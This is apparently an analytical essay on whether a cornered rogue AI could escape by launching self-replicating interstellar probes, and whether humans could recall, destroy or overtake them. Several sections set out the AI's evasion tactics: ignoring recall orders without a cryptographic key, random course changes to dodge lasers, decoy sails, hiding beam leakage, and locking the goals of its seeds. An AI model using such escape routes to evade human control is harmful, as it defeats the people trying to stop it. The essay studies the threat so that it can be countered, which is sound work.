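The slow case becomes credible if someone can build a fusion engine that weighs well under a tonne or make much lighter superconducting wire. The medium case is doubtful unless the seed weighs only grams. In the story of the cornered AI, thirty probes of one tonne each fly at 0.5c. With an exhaust speed of 0.1c, each would have only 4 kilograms left when it stopped. The fast case requires far more antimatter than humans have ever made, or a kind of brake that nobody has designed.

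An AI short of time would also have trouble testing the probes' brakes. It could test a fusion engine near the Sun, but to test a magnetic sail properly it would have to send one through interstellar gas at full speed and wait years for the result. If it launched without that test and the design was wrong, all thirty probes would fly past their stars.

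## How fast would the probes multiply, and would the copies keep the same goal?

If the seeds work, a fleet of self-replicating probes could cross the galaxy in 200,000 to 11 million years. Most of that range comes from the settling delay, the time between a seed's arrival at a star and its first onward launch. The probes could probably copy their stored instructions almost perfectly. The AI systems running the colonies are much less certain to keep the original goal, because they would also have to learn.

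### How long is the settling delay?

Freitas's 1980 estimate is still the most complete. In his design, a 443-tonne seed spends 500 years growing into a 346,000-tonne factory, which spends another 500 years building one probe, so the first onward launch comes about 1,000 years after arrival. Without growing first, the seed would need 390,000 years to build the probe.

The growing factory doubles in mass about every 52 years, which Freitas considered fairly modest for automated industry. Even at that rate, the first launch could come sooner than he scheduled. If the factory grew for about 640 years, it could then build the probe in another 75 and launch it after a little over 700 years in total. If it grew for 1,000 years, it could launch three probes every two years.

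The factory is slow partly because the probe weighs 10.7 million tonnes, 94 percent of it fusion fuel. Electronics also slow it down. Making them on schedule would have taken about 700 tonnes of specialised machines, more than the whole seed weighs, so in Freitas's plan some of the robots spend the first 267 years building more of themselves. These numbers are rough because he based the seed's mix of materials on annual US consumption in the 1970s and, as he acknowledged, nobody had done a detailed design study of a ship this size.

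A NASA team of the same period considered a lighter seed, a 100-ton factory on the Moon, according to the National Space Society's *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982). The team had to ask whether the factory could do everything it needed with lunar materials and existing methods. To show what self-replication would add, Freitas and Merkle say that 100 tons of machinery that couldn't copy itself would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells.

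Ellery argues that newer methods would simplify Freitas's factory. 3D printing could combine much of the work of making and assembling parts. A probe that carried no fuel would not need the balloon factories that collect it from a giant planet or the tankers that haul it away. By Freitas's figures, these make up half of the factory's mass. The probe would still need a way to brake. Ellery reports 3D-printed electric motors and a possible way to print circuits for neural networks, but a printed motor doesn't show that a machine can make all its own parts, or how quickly a whole factory could double.

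Borgue and Hein have proposed a smaller probe that copies only some of its parts. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) cites an argument that small probes of this kind are feasible in the near term. But if such a probe carries only enough chips for ten copies, the fleet stops growing after those ten unless a colony develops a way to make chips.

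For a light seed, the delay depends mainly on how fast its industry doubles:

settling delay ≈ doubling time × number of doublings needed

Suppose a one-tonne seed must grow into a million-tonne industry before it can launch anything. That takes 20 doublings. If the whole industry were solar collectors weighing a kilogram per square metre, they would cover 1,000 square kilometres. At the same distance from a Sun-like star as Mercury is from the Sun, they would take about eight months to collect the energy for one laser launch in the medium case. At Freitas's growth rate, 20 doublings take about 1,040 years. To keep the delay to 10 years, the industry would have to double every six months. A 4-kilogram seed, all that was left of the one-tonne probe after braking from 0.5c with a fusion rocket, would need 28 doublings.

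Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for mining Mercury implies doubling times of under a year, but the plan starts with a working industry. The world economy takes more than 20 years to double. A 10-year delay is therefore optimistic for machines that nobody has built. In *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration*, Valdes and Freitas tried a 50-year reproduction time and called even that difficult to defend with 1980 technology.

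### How fast would the frontier move?

If each colony launched two probes, and distance were no obstacle, 37 generations would be enough to reach 100 billion stars. In practice the fleet soon runs out of unclaimed stars nearby, and after that it can grow only as fast as its frontier moves outwards. Each step takes the travel time plus the settling delay:

frontier speed = hop distance / (travel time + settling delay)

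If probes travel at 0.1c in hops of 10 light-years, with a 500-year delay at each stop, each step takes 100 + 500 = 600 years. The frontier then moves at 10/600, or 0.017c, and covers 100,000 light-years in 6 million years. At 0.5c with a 10-year delay, each step takes 30 years, the frontier moves at 0.33c, and the crossing takes 300,000 years. The table gives crossing times for other combinations of speed and delay, also for 10-light-year hops.

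| Probe speed | 10-year delay | 500-year delay | 1,000-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 1.1 million years | 6.0 million | 11.0 million |
| 0.2c (slow case) | 600,000 years | 5.5 million | 10.5 million |
| 0.5c (medium case) | 300,000 years | 5.2 million | 10.2 million |
| 0.9c (fast case) | 210,000 years | 5.1 million | 10.1 million |

With a 500-year delay at each stop, making the probes nine times faster shortens the crossing by only 15 percent. Longer hops shorten it much more, because the fleet stops less often. At 0.1c with the same delay, hops of 100 light-years would cut the crossing from 6 million years to 1.5 million.

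Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, uses the same formula with hops of 100 light-years, a speed of 0.01c and a delay of 1,000 years. His frontier moves at 0.009c and crosses the galaxy in about 10 million years. Probes travelling at 0.1c in hops of 10 light-years, with the same delay, would spread at the same speed. But Barlow's probes would have to survive for 10,000 years between stars, and he simply assumes that nine in ten would.

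Wiley cites earlier estimates of 4 million to 300 million years to fill the galaxy. Nicholson and Forgan (2013) simulated the exploration of 200,000 stars by probes about as fast as Voyager 1 in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*. Self-replication cut the time from about 10 billion years for a single probe to between 5 and 10 million years. For the whole galaxy, they extrapolated roughly 100 million years for probes using only their engines, or 10 million for probes that also gained speed by swinging past stars.

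The first of those figures can't be right for a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. At the simulation's top engine speed of 0.00003c, a probe would take 3.3 billion years to cross it without stopping. The second requires the probes to travel nearly all the way at about 0.01c, the highest speed they can reach by swinging past stars. The simulation also has no settling delay, because its probes gather material in flight and build their copies before they arrive. It is therefore little help in estimating how fast seeds that have to land and mine would multiply.

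The first few thousand years would matter more to humans than the last few million. Barlow estimates that about 15,000 stars lie within 100 light-years of Earth. A frontier moving at 0.017c would reach the edge of that region in about 6,000 years, and one moving at 0.33c would reach it in about 300.

### Copying errors

With hops of 10 light-years, the probes at the far side of the galaxy would be about 10,000 generations removed from the original, or about 1,000 with Barlow's longer hops. Digital storage can keep the instructions intact through that many generations of copying.

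A majority vote among several stored copies, as in Freitas's design, removes almost all errors. Suppose each copy has a one in a million chance of being wrong at a given bit, and the errors are independent. A vote among three copies fails only if at least two are wrong, which happens about three times in a trillion. Freitas's description of his probe and factory takes up about 9 trillion bits, a little over a terabyte, so about 27 bits would still be wrong. With five copies, at least three have to be wrong, and on average only one bit would be wrong for every 11,000 times the whole description is copied.

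A checksum can catch the remaining errors. If it is 256 bits long, a random error has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of going unnoticed. The colony would discard the faulty copy and make another. Wiley adds that ordinary computer memory constantly leaks charge, so computers rewrite each bit thousands of times a second, with hardly any uncorrected errors.

The assumption of independent errors is the weak point, because a fault in the machine that reads the copies or the program that checks them could make all five give the same wrong answer. Copying a probe also involves more than copying its instructions. Nicholson and Forgan object to Wiley's comparison with cell division, because a probe would have many parts that each correspond to a cell, as well as complicated software. They still agree with him that mutation is not a good enough reason to think no civilisation would ever build probes.

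The biologist Axel Kowald argued in 2015 that errors in the machinery would eventually stop any such fleet, and offered this as a reason why no alien probes are here. An inaccurate machine builds parts for the next machine, which may then be even less accurate. A simple model shows how this could run away:

share of faulty parts in the next generation = e + k × share in this generation

Here e is the share of parts that develop new faults in each generation, and k measures how strongly old faults cause further ones. If e is 0.1 percent and k is 0.5, the total share of faulty parts levels off at 0.2 percent. If k is 1.1, every part is faulty before the fiftieth generation, and a fleet making hops of 10 light-years breaks down within 500 light-years of its start. Biologists call this kind of runaway buildup of errors an error catastrophe.

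Ellery replies that there is no error catastrophe as long as the probe's "genetic" instructions stay intact, and that a fleet keeps expanding while it replicates faster than it fails. A badly worn machine could still misread intact instructions or build to the wrong size. But the colony could measure its tools against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which doesn't wear out and is the same at every star. Engineers on Earth have also repeatedly used crude tools to make more precise ones, which would be impossible if k were always above 1.

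Kowald also claims that, with limited resources and lifespans, the best design always allows enough errors to end in breakdown. This depends on what "best" means. An AI that wanted the whole galaxy could accept slower expansion to allow more checking. For probes travelling at 0.5c, doubling a 10-year settling delay would slow the frontier only from 0.33c to 0.25c.

### Changes that a checksum would not catch

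A checksum can confirm that a file matches an earlier one, but it offers no protection if a colony decides to change the file. A colony would have good reasons to do so if, for example, its asteroids contained different minerals from those at home or it invented a better engine. Tipler, quoted in *Chapter 6 More Recent Developments*, part of a history of self-replicating machines, considered changeable designs an advantage. A probe would never become obsolete because its makers could send it new designs by radio. Barlow would also allow updates but warns that they would make colonies more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses.

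Suppose a colony's AI rewrites part of its own software or trains a successor, and the new version has a slightly different goal. The colony computes a new checksum, and all later copies match it. Error correction then preserves the new goal as faithfully as the old one. The change could be as subtle as how the AI interprets its goal. An AI that wants paperclips might reach a star system with little steel and have to decide whether a loop of carbon fibre counts as one. Two colonies could decide differently without either making a copying error.

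The rogue AI could guard against changes to its goal by putting an unmodified copy of its original software in every new seed. Each colony would learn what it needed and pass none of it on, so changes could not build up from one generation to the next. Living things do something similar, since children don't inherit the skills their parents have learned. However, every colony would have to start from the same knowledge. The scheme also relies on each colony to load the original software into its seeds, and a colony whose goal had already changed might load its own version instead.

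Another option is to limit what the colonies can think about. Barlow suggests making probes highly skilled within a narrow range, and Ellery wants their AI to be able to replicate but constrained in what else it can do. Both want to keep the probes safe for their makers. A rogue AI could use the same approach to keep its seeds loyal, though a narrow system would be worse at handling an unfamiliar star or an attack on the young colony.

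Even a small chance of drift adds up. If the goal changes with probability ε in each generation, and never changes back, the share of lines that still have the original goal after n generations is:

share unchanged = (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a thousand, 99 percent of lines are unchanged after 10 generations, when the frontier is 100 light-years away. After 10,000 generations, about one in 22,000 is unchanged. For 99 percent to remain unchanged after crossing the galaxy, ε would have to be about one in a million. Nobody knows what ε would be for an AI that learns, but the colonies nearest Earth would be the least likely to have drifted.

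### What would drift do to the fleet?

Some changes would end a line of probes. A colony might lose interest in launching more, or alter its probes so badly that they no longer worked. Neighbouring colonies could then settle the stars that line had missed.

Other changes would split the fleet into rivals. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan 2019) models an extreme version, in which some probes mutate into predators that take other probes apart for material. Forgan simulated both kinds at 500 stars, with probes moving between neighbouring systems. In his basic case, the two populations rose and fell in cycles of about nine million years, with smaller swings each time, until both held steady with many of the original probes still working. Variation between stars could keep the numbers fluctuating, but predation never came close to clearing the galaxy of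 probes.

Forgan's predators starve when they run out of prey. Chen and colleagues think this is unrealistic, because a probe that stopped recognising its relatives would probably still know how to mine an asteroid. With x for the number of original probes and y for the number of predators, their model is:

dx/dt = (α − B)x − βxy

dy/dt = (A − γ)y + δxy + Bx

The original probes multiply at rate α, turn into predators at rate B and lose members to predators at a rate set by β. Predators multiply at rate A using raw material and fail at rate γ, and δ is the extra growth they get from eating other probes. If A is larger than γ, the number of predators, y, keeps growing even without other probes to eat. Eventually βy exceeds α − B, and the original probes die out, while the predators continue to multiply exponentially.

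A designer might add a "kill code" that stops a probe from gathering material once it has mutated too far, but according to the same model, this could backfire. Chen and colleagues warn that the code ties gathering material to recognising relatives, so a single mutation could damage both and produce a predator that lives only on the original probes. The population would then rise and fall, as in Forgan's model, or level off. Chen and colleagues recommend leaving the two systems separate if the fleet is meant to keep growing.

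Neither model uses measured rates, and Chen and colleagues leave out distance. Wiley argues that predators could not catch the original probes at the frontier, because the predators fly no faster and also have to stop to build copies. Nicholson and Forgan accept this but note, citing Wiley, that probes left behind in settled systems would be easier to catch. Predators might therefore take over those systems while the original probes kept advancing.

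Selection would favour faster probes at the frontier. If one line of probes skipped some safety checks and cut its settling delay from 500 years to 400, its frontier would move at 0.02c instead of 0.017c, assuming hops of 10 light-years at 0.1c. By the time it had travelled 100,000 light-years, a line that kept the checks would have covered about 83,000. The faster line would reach the unclaimed stars first, whatever its goal, and its copies would inherit the shorter delay. This selection requires inherited differences between probes, so an AI that kept its seeds identical would also prevent it.

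A change in the probes' goals would do little for humanity unless the probes also stopped working. A colony that no longer shared the rogue AI's goals would be unlikely to share humanity's instead, and it would still occupy its star.

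## Could a launched probe be recalled, destroyed or overtaken?

A radio message can catch up with any probe, but it only helps if the probe obeys it. A fast enough ship can also overtake a slow probe if it leaves in time. Whether it can do so before the probe arrives depends on the probe's speed, head start and distance to its destination. At 0.9c, a six-month head start would guarantee that a probe reached the nearest star before any pursuer, while at 0.1c, a faster ship could still overtake it after a thirty-year head start.

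### Recall

A recall order travels at the speed of light, so it would eventually catch a probe that was still flying. If humans send it Δt years after the launch, the time from launch until it arrives is:

t = Δt / (1 − v/c)

An order sent ten years after launch would take another 2.5 years to reach a probe travelling at 0.2c. It would take 90 years to reach a probe travelling at 0.9c, which would by then be 90 light-years away.

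The probe couldn't return even if ordered to, because it can brake at most once and there is no launcher ahead to push it back. An order could only make it erase its seed or fly past its target star without stopping.

Recalling a probe would depend on the AI making a mistake, because the probe would need a receiver and software that accepts the order. A rogue AI would have good reason to leave out both, since its enemies could use them. If it wanted to send its probes new designs, as Tipler and Barlow suggested for ordinary probes, it could make them ignore any message that lacked the right cryptographic key. Humans would then have to seize the key before the AI destroyed it.

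### What a launch reveals

A laser launch would be very hard for humans to miss. In the medium case, the array would emit about 1,300 terawatts of light and the same amount of heat for 12 hours. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the heat would be about as bright as a star in the Plough, though nearly all of it would be infrared. A magnetic launcher has no beam, but it would give off nearly 800 terawatts of heat for about five hours, along a track from the Sun to Saturn's orbit.

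Light that misses the sail is less useful to people at home, because it travels outwards in the probe's direction. *Power Beaming Leakage Radiation as a SETI Observable* (2016) suggests that spill from such beams may be the easiest sign of an advanced civilisation to detect from afar. In *Optical Flashes from Beam-Driven Light Sails with the Roman, Rubin and Euclid*, Guillochon and Loeb (2026) calculate how much light a 10-kilometre array would spill while pushing a one-tonne craft at one Earth gravity, which takes 1.5 terawatts. If the array's 40-metre tiles are typically out of step by a tenth of a wavelength, 5.4 percent of the light, or about 80 gigawatts, misses the sail. A space telescope anywhere in the galaxy could see this spill as a flash lasting about a minute if the beam pointed almost straight at the telescope.

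*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) points out that a beam that matched its sail perfectly would leak nothing, and that the builders would try to minimise leakage anyway. By Guillochon and Loeb's figures, keeping the tiles in phase to within a ninetieth of a wavelength would cut the leakage to 0.08 percent. An AI could therefore hide most of the leakage but not the heat.

The launch is also the best time to attack. The launcher can't move out of the way, and the sail is a kilometre wide, very thin and under great strain. Guillochon and Loeb cite research in which a speck of dust caused a destructive hot spot on a sail at about one gigawatt per square metre. The beam in the medium case delivers a higher intensity, about 1.7 gigawatts per square metre.

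Shutting down the launcher after six of the twelve hours might not prevent the escape, because the probe would already be moving at 0.28c. If it could correct its aim, it would reach the nearest star in 15 years instead of 8.4. Stopping there would also be easier, because a fusion rocket would need a mass ratio of 17 instead of 243.

### Finding a coasting probe

Once the launcher is off, the probe is almost invisible. If it were one light-year away and had a white rear surface of 0.1 square metres, a telescope 39 metres wide would receive one photon of reflected sunlight from it about every 100 billion years.

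That figure ignores the probe's motion, which makes a receding probe even fainter. Garcia-Escartin and Chamorro-Posada (2012), in *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers*, worked out how a fast-moving mirror changes the light it reflects. By their formula, a receding probe looks 5 times fainter than a stationary one at 0.2c, 81 times fainter at 0.5c and 130,000 times fainter at 0.9c. An approaching probe looks brighter by the same factors, so an observer at the target star would see it much better than one at home.

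The probe's heat is easier to detect, but still far too faint. At 0.5c, gas striking the front would heat the probe with about 400 watts. From one light-year away, the James Webb Space Telescope would collect roughly one photon of that heat per century.

Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, suggest detecting a fast craft by the way it scatters the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. As the craft passed an observer, the scattered radiation would quickly grow more intense while its apparent temperature fell, a pattern they do not expect from any natural source. In their examples, the effect is clear at 95% and 99% of the speed of light but much weaker at 64%. They do not settle how far away it could be detected.

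Radar would give more information if the echo were strong enough. *Electromagnetic Pulse Scattering by a Spacecraft Nearing Light Speed* (2017) calculated the echoes from a small metal model spacecraft and found that their strength could help reveal a craft's speed. But the signal spreads out both on its way to the probe and on its way back. If humans aimed a 100-gigawatt laser from a 10-kilometre array exactly at a probe one light-year away, and used the whole array to collect the reflection, they would catch about one photon every nine years, before allowing for the probe's motion.

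Humans would have to rely on what they learned during the launch. If they measured the probe's direction and speed then, they could predict its path, but they probably couldn't check whether the probe had stayed on it.

### Shooting at the probe

A laser would reach the probe fastest, but its beam spreads with distance:

radius of the spot = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / array width

For light with a wavelength of one micrometre, a 10-kilometre array and a distance of one light-year, that gives:

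1.22 × 10⁻⁶ × 9.46 × 10¹⁵ / 10⁴ ≈ 1.15 × 10⁶ metres

The beam's spot is about 1,150 kilometres in radius, so a 100-gigawatt beam delivers only about 0.02 watts per square metre. Sunlight on Earth is roughly 60,000 times stronger. Even the 1,300-terawatt launcher would deliver about 300 watts per square metre at that distance, and a probe receding at 0.5c would receive about a third of that because its motion weakens the light.

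A wider array could damage the probe. An array 1,000 kilometres wide would focus the beam to a spot with a radius of 11.5 kilometres. A beam of about 1,250 terawatts could then heat a black surface on the medium-case probe to about 2,000 kelvin, which is hot enough to melt steel.

But the humans would also have to hit the probe. To strike it one light-year out, they would have to fire the beam when they see the probe only a third of a light-year away. The probe would take about 16 months to travel between those two points, and drifting sideways at three centimetres a second would move it out of the beam's 1,150-kilometre spot in that time. A one-tonne probe could reach that sideways speed with about ten grams of ordinary rocket propellant. It could make small random course changes throughout the voyage, so it wouldn't need to detect the attack in advance.

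A solid projectile would destroy the probe if it hit. A projectile travelling at 0.5c would approach a probe travelling at 0.2c at a relative speed of 0.33c, at which each gram has the energy of about 1,300 tonnes of TNT. The projectile would also strike from behind, where the probe has little reason to carry a shield. But the probe would be hard to hit, because it would be only about 36 centimetres wide.

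Dust would cover a larger area. If humans knew the probe's path to within 1,000 kilometres, they could spread 1.3 tonnes of dust over a circle of that radius and expect one hit on average. Each grain would be 15 micrometres in radius and strike with the energy of about 55 grams of TNT, which might not be enough to destroy the probe. If the probe could have drifted at one metre a second for ten years, the circle would need a radius of more than 300,000 kilometres, and filling it would take over 100,000 tonnes of dust.

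### Overtaking

Humans don't have to hit the probe to stop it from taking a star. They could get there first.

Suppose the rogue probe travels at speed v1 and the pursuer leaves Δt years later at a higher speed, v2. After t years, the probe has covered v1 × t, and the pursuer has covered v2 × (t − Δt). Setting the two distances equal gives the time at which the pursuer catches up:

t = v2 × Δt / (v2 − v1)

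Multiplying by v1 gives the distance from home:

x = v1 × v2 × Δt / (v2 − v1)

If a probe at 0.2c has a ten-year head start on a pursuer at 0.5c, the pursuer passes it after 3.3 light-years (0.2 × 0.5 × 10 / 0.3), before it reaches the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away. With the same head start, a probe at 0.9c stays ahead of a pursuer at 0.99c for 99 light-years, so it would reach almost any of the roughly 15,000 stars within 100 light-years first.

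A pursuer that overtook the probe but flew straight through the target system could do little about the probe when it arrived years later. To stay in the system, the pursuer would have to brake from a higher speed than the probe. If it braked with a fusion rocket with an exhaust speed of 0.1c, a craft stopping from 0.5c would take about 240 times as much energy to launch as one stopping from 0.2c, because it would be moving faster and carrying more fuel.

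Slow braking also lengthens the trip, so the formula should use average speeds. The 1,100-tonne craft with a magnetic sail cruises at 0.2c but takes about 80 years to reach Proxima Centauri, an average of only about 0.05c.

How much a pursuer gains by arriving before the probe depends on what it carries. If it carries a seed of its own, a one-year lead would give it an industry four times as large as the probe's if industries double every six months, but only about 1 percent larger at the growth rate of Freitas's factory. A pursuer carrying ready-to-use weapons would need less of a lead. It could watch for the approaching probe, which would look brighter from the front and which braking would reveal, and attack before the probe's seed had built anything. A pursuer that arrived late would have to fight an established colony.

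### Would later ships be faster?

If propulsion keeps improving, a later ship may overtake an earlier one. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an incentive trap, because travellers who expect to be overtaken have a reason to keep postponing their departure. In a 1944 story by A. E. van Vogt, travellers spend 500 years going to Alpha Centauri and find that people who left after them have already settled it.

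Kennedy's "wait calculation" finds the best time to leave. If the trip would take τ years with today's ships, and speeds double every h years, then leaving after t years gives:

total time = t + τ / 2^(t/h)

A probe that launches later arrives sooner if waiting shortens the trip by more than the time spent waiting. The total of waiting and travel time is smallest when the trip has come down to about 1.44 × h years, where h is the number of years the trip time takes to halve. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's example of a six-light-year journey with growth of 1.4 percent a year. The best time to leave was about 635 years away, and the trip would take another 145 years.

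Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found much shorter waits. He estimated that top speeds had doubled every 15 years between a steam locomotive of 1804 and Voyager 1. If that continued, a trip that now took 100 years would be worth delaying by 33 years, after which it would take 22. Once a trip takes less than about 22 years, waiting gains nothing. Speeds can't keep doubling near the speed of light, so he also modelled continued growth in the probe's kinetic energy. On that basis, a probe bound for Alpha Centauri should leave as soon as it can travel at about 0.2c. A probe bound for 70 Ophiuchi, 16.6 light-years away, should wait another 25 years and travel at 0.57c.

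These figures suggest that a rogue probe would be safest from later ships if it headed for the nearest stars. A slow-case probe reaches Proxima Centauri in 21 years, just below Heller's threshold, so steady progress alone would not produce a ship that could get there first. The same probe would take 83 years to reach 70 Ophiuchi. A pursuer on Heller's schedule would arrive there 54 years after the rogue launch, 29 years before the probe.

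Kennedy (2013), in *The Wait Calculation*, concluded that voyagers who leave at the best moment arrive before any who leave earlier or later. He also noted that the voyagers' technology stops advancing once they leave. A cornered AI can't choose when to launch, so it may have to send a probe that its pursuers can soon improve on.

Speeds will probably not keep growing at the historical rate. Heller doesn't claim that they will, and no spacecraft launched since Voyager 1 in 1977 is leaving the Solar System faster. If speeds had doubled every 15 years since then, a new craft would be nearly ten times as fast. A breakthrough could change this, but Kennedy, in a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, thinks travellers should not wait for one.

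The struggle with the AI could also break the trend in either direction. Humans might capture the launcher intact and be able to send pursuers within months. But pursuers of the same mass, launched at the same power, would travel at the same speed as the probes and never catch up. A pursuer would also need a very capable AI to run it, and people who had just defeated a rogue AI might hesitate to build another powerful one and send it out of reach.

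### Many probes and decoys

In the story of the cornered AI, thirty probes set out for ten stars. The humans could send one or more pursuers to each star, so they would not need one for every probe. A probe's launch direction also limits which stars it can reach. Turning by even one degree at 0.5c would require a sideways speed of about 2,600 kilometres a second. The probe could still continue to a more distant star on nearly the same line.

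But the humans would have to win at all ten stars, because one surviving colony would be enough for the AI. If they had an independent 90 percent chance of winning at each star, their chance of winning at all ten would be about 35 percent.

The AI could make this harder with decoys, such as bare sails with no seed. Launching the 200-kilogram sail alone would take about a fifth of the energy of a full launch. Observers might be able to tell a decoy from a real probe, because a lighter craft accelerates faster under the same beam power. Anyone who measured the beam power and the acceleration could work out the craft's mass. The AI could let most of the beam miss the decoy so that it accelerated like a real probe, but the decoy would then use as much energy as a real launch.

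The AI could also send decoys towards stars it had no plans for, forcing the humans to spread their pursuers more thinly. The humans might do better to send pursuers to every nearby star without trying to work out which probes are real.

### When is a probe uncatchable?

No pursuer can travel faster than light, so a long enough head start guarantees that the probe arrives first. For a star d light-years away, that head start is:

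Δt = d × (c/v1 − 1) years

This is four years per light-year in the slow case, one year in the medium case and about 40 days in the fast case. Real pursuers would be slower than light, so they could make up less time. The table shows the longest head start that various pursuers could overcome, ignoring braking time for both craft.

| Rogue probe | Pursuer | To Proxima Centauri | To a star 100 light-years away |
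|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.2c | 21 years | 500 years |
| 0.1c | 0.5c | 34 years | 800 years |
| 0.2c | 0.5c | 13 years | 300 years |
| 0.5c | 0.9c | 3.7 years | 89 years |
| 0.9c | 0.99c | 5 months | 10 years |

In practice, humans could not catch medium or fast probes headed for the nearest stars. To reach Proxima Centauri before a probe travelling at 0.5c, they would have to launch an interceptor at close to the speed of light within about four years of the probe's departure, and the interceptor would have to be able to stop there. Humans would have longer to respond to probes headed for more distant stars, but the rogue fleet could build colonies along the way and launch new probes from them.

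The probes with the most credible means of braking are much slower. The 400-tonne craft with a magnetic sail would take 100 years to reach Proxima Centauri. The 1,100-tonne version could leave almost 20 years later and still arrive first, and a fusion rocket cruising at 0.2c could leave almost 80 years later. Humans could therefore overtake probes like these, but they would need a bigger or more advanced craft than the AI's.

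## Could a later, aligned expansion dislodge an established colony?

An aligned expansion is the settlement of space by humans or by AI systems that act on human values. It could probably destroy a rogue colony if it attacked within the colony's first few decades or controlled many more stars. A rogue AI that held most of a galaxy would be much harder to remove. Most writing on the subject concerns wars between equals that each control a galaxy, which is a poor guide to a fight over a single star.

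### The colony's first decades

Suppose a colony begins with 1 megawatt of power. At Mercury's distance from a Sun-like star, solar collectors a little larger than a tennis court could supply that. If its power doubles every year, the number of doublings it needs to use the star's whole output is:

log₂(3.8 × 10²⁶ watts / 10⁶ watts) ≈ 68

The colony stays small for most of that time. After 58 years, it still has less than a thousandth of the star's output.

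Now suppose humans learn of the colony only when they see its probe brake. If the star is 10 light-years away, the light takes 10 years to reach them, and a craft that leaves immediately at 0.9c takes another 11. By then the colony has grown for 21 years and has about 2 terawatts, roughly a tenth of what the world uses now. The result depends enormously on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Colony's power when the 0.9c craft arrives | Time to use the whole star |
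|---|---|---|
| 1 month | The star's whole output | 6 years |
| 6 months | 5 million terawatts | 34 years |
| 1 year | 2 terawatts | 68 years |
| 5 years | 19 megawatts | 340 years |
| 52 years (Freitas's factory) | 1.3 megawatts | 3,600 years |

If the colony doubled every month, it would be using the whole star four years before light from its arrival reached Earth. At the growth rate of Freitas's factory, it would hardly have started by then.

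Nobody knows which row is closest. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that a full Dyson swarm around the Sun would take 20 to 60 years to build. The estimate rests mostly on an unpublished model, and the essay imagines that advanced robots might turn asteroid material into solar collectors within days or weeks. A commenter calculates that a million-tonne industry doubling every month could take Mercury apart in about four years, if it could get rid of the heat. The author replies that some scarce material, perhaps one needed for computers, could limit the growth rate instead. A seed would also start with far less than a million tonnes.

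A slower response gives the colony longer to grow. If the colony doubled every year, it would be using about 1,100 terawatts by the time a craft travelling at 0.5c arrived, and 0.3 percent of the star's output by the time one travelling at 0.2c arrived. Beyond about 32 light-years, even a 0.9c craft would arrive after the colony was using the star's entire output. Humans who had watched the original launch could respond sooner.

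One hit could destroy a 2-terawatt colony if all its industry were in one place. A one-tonne projectile at 0.9c carries as much energy as the colony uses in about 20 months, and several times the energy needed to vaporise a rocky asteroid a kilometre across. But the attacker would have to find the colony's asteroid. From 10 light-years away, the James Webb Space Telescope would collect only a few photons a minute of the colony's waste heat, and the star's glare would hide them. The attacker would therefore need to send scouts, or weapons that could search for their own targets, and the colony would have good reason to hide spare seeds around the system.

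### War between galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (November 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge considers the opposite extreme, a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each galaxy belongs to a K3 civilisation, one that uses the energy of a whole galaxy, and neither civilisation has anything left to invent. He concludes that the war would be defence-dominant, meaning that defending would take far fewer resources than attacking.

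The attacker's first weapon is a laser. Millidge estimates that a galaxy could focus 10³⁵ watts on a spot a few hundred kilometres in radius. He puts the energy needed to blow the Earth apart at about 10³² joules, which the beam would deliver in about a thousandth of a second. (He gives ten microseconds, which is an arithmetic error.) The beam would arrive without warning, because no signal could outrun it.

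However, the attacker's information about its target will be five million years out of date when the beam arrives, because light from the target takes 2.5 million years to reach the attacker and the beam takes as long to travel back. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit after that delay, but a habitat that occasionally changes course could be almost anywhere. Millidge therefore suggests that a careful defender would spread out into billions of mobile habitats, fuelled by hydrogen taken from its stars. This would be less efficient than living around the stars, and it would slow down any mind that depended on fast communication between its parts.

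Fast projectiles can look for targets as they approach and steer into them, so they could hit the mobile habitats that lasers would miss. But a projectile at 0.9c takes about 280,000 years longer than light to cross the gap, which could give the defender a long warning. The defender also needs only to blind the projectile's sensors, damage its steering and push it slightly off course, after which it will probably never hit anything.

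Invasion ships are the weakest option because they give themselves away when they brake, are fragile, and are millions of years from any help. Millidge expects an attacker to send them only after long bombardment has broken the defences. They would probably be small self-replicating probes that settle in the wreckage, build industry there and fire at the defender from close range.

He concludes that such a war would normally use up more resources than the attacker could gain. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would end up with more of them by staying in its own galaxy. He makes an exception for attackers who hate the defender enough to accept that loss. Two other exceptions matter more for a rogue colony. An attacker might destroy a young or unprepared civilisation with few resources, and fights between neighbouring stars are much more evenly balanced.

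Rob Wiblin presented Millidge's argument in a 2026 video for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He was more cautious than Millidge about the lasers, saying that nobody can be sure a galaxy could coordinate them. He added that if mature civilisations are so hard to remove, "whoever grabs a galaxy first likely keeps it", and the settlement phase decides almost everything. This would help a rogue AI that reached an empty galaxy first, but it wouldn't protect a colony that was still growing.

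### Checking the physics

Millidge says that lasers with apertures "thousands of kilometers across" would be enough to hit small targets in another galaxy. The formula that gave the size of a laser's spot at a fleeing probe gives a much larger figure. For light with a wavelength of one micrometre and a spot 300 kilometres in radius:

aperture = 1.22 × 10⁻⁶ × 2.4 × 10²² / (3 × 10⁵) ≈ 10¹¹ metres

That is about 100 million kilometres, two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. In the same essay, Millidge gives the defenders telescope networks about 100 au wide, so he would presumably not consider a laser this wide impossible. But a laser array can't be mostly gaps, as a telescope network can, without sending most of its light outside the central spot. An array without gaps would cover about 7 × 10²¹ square metres, or about 2.6 percent of the area of a sphere around the Sun at the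 Earth's distance.

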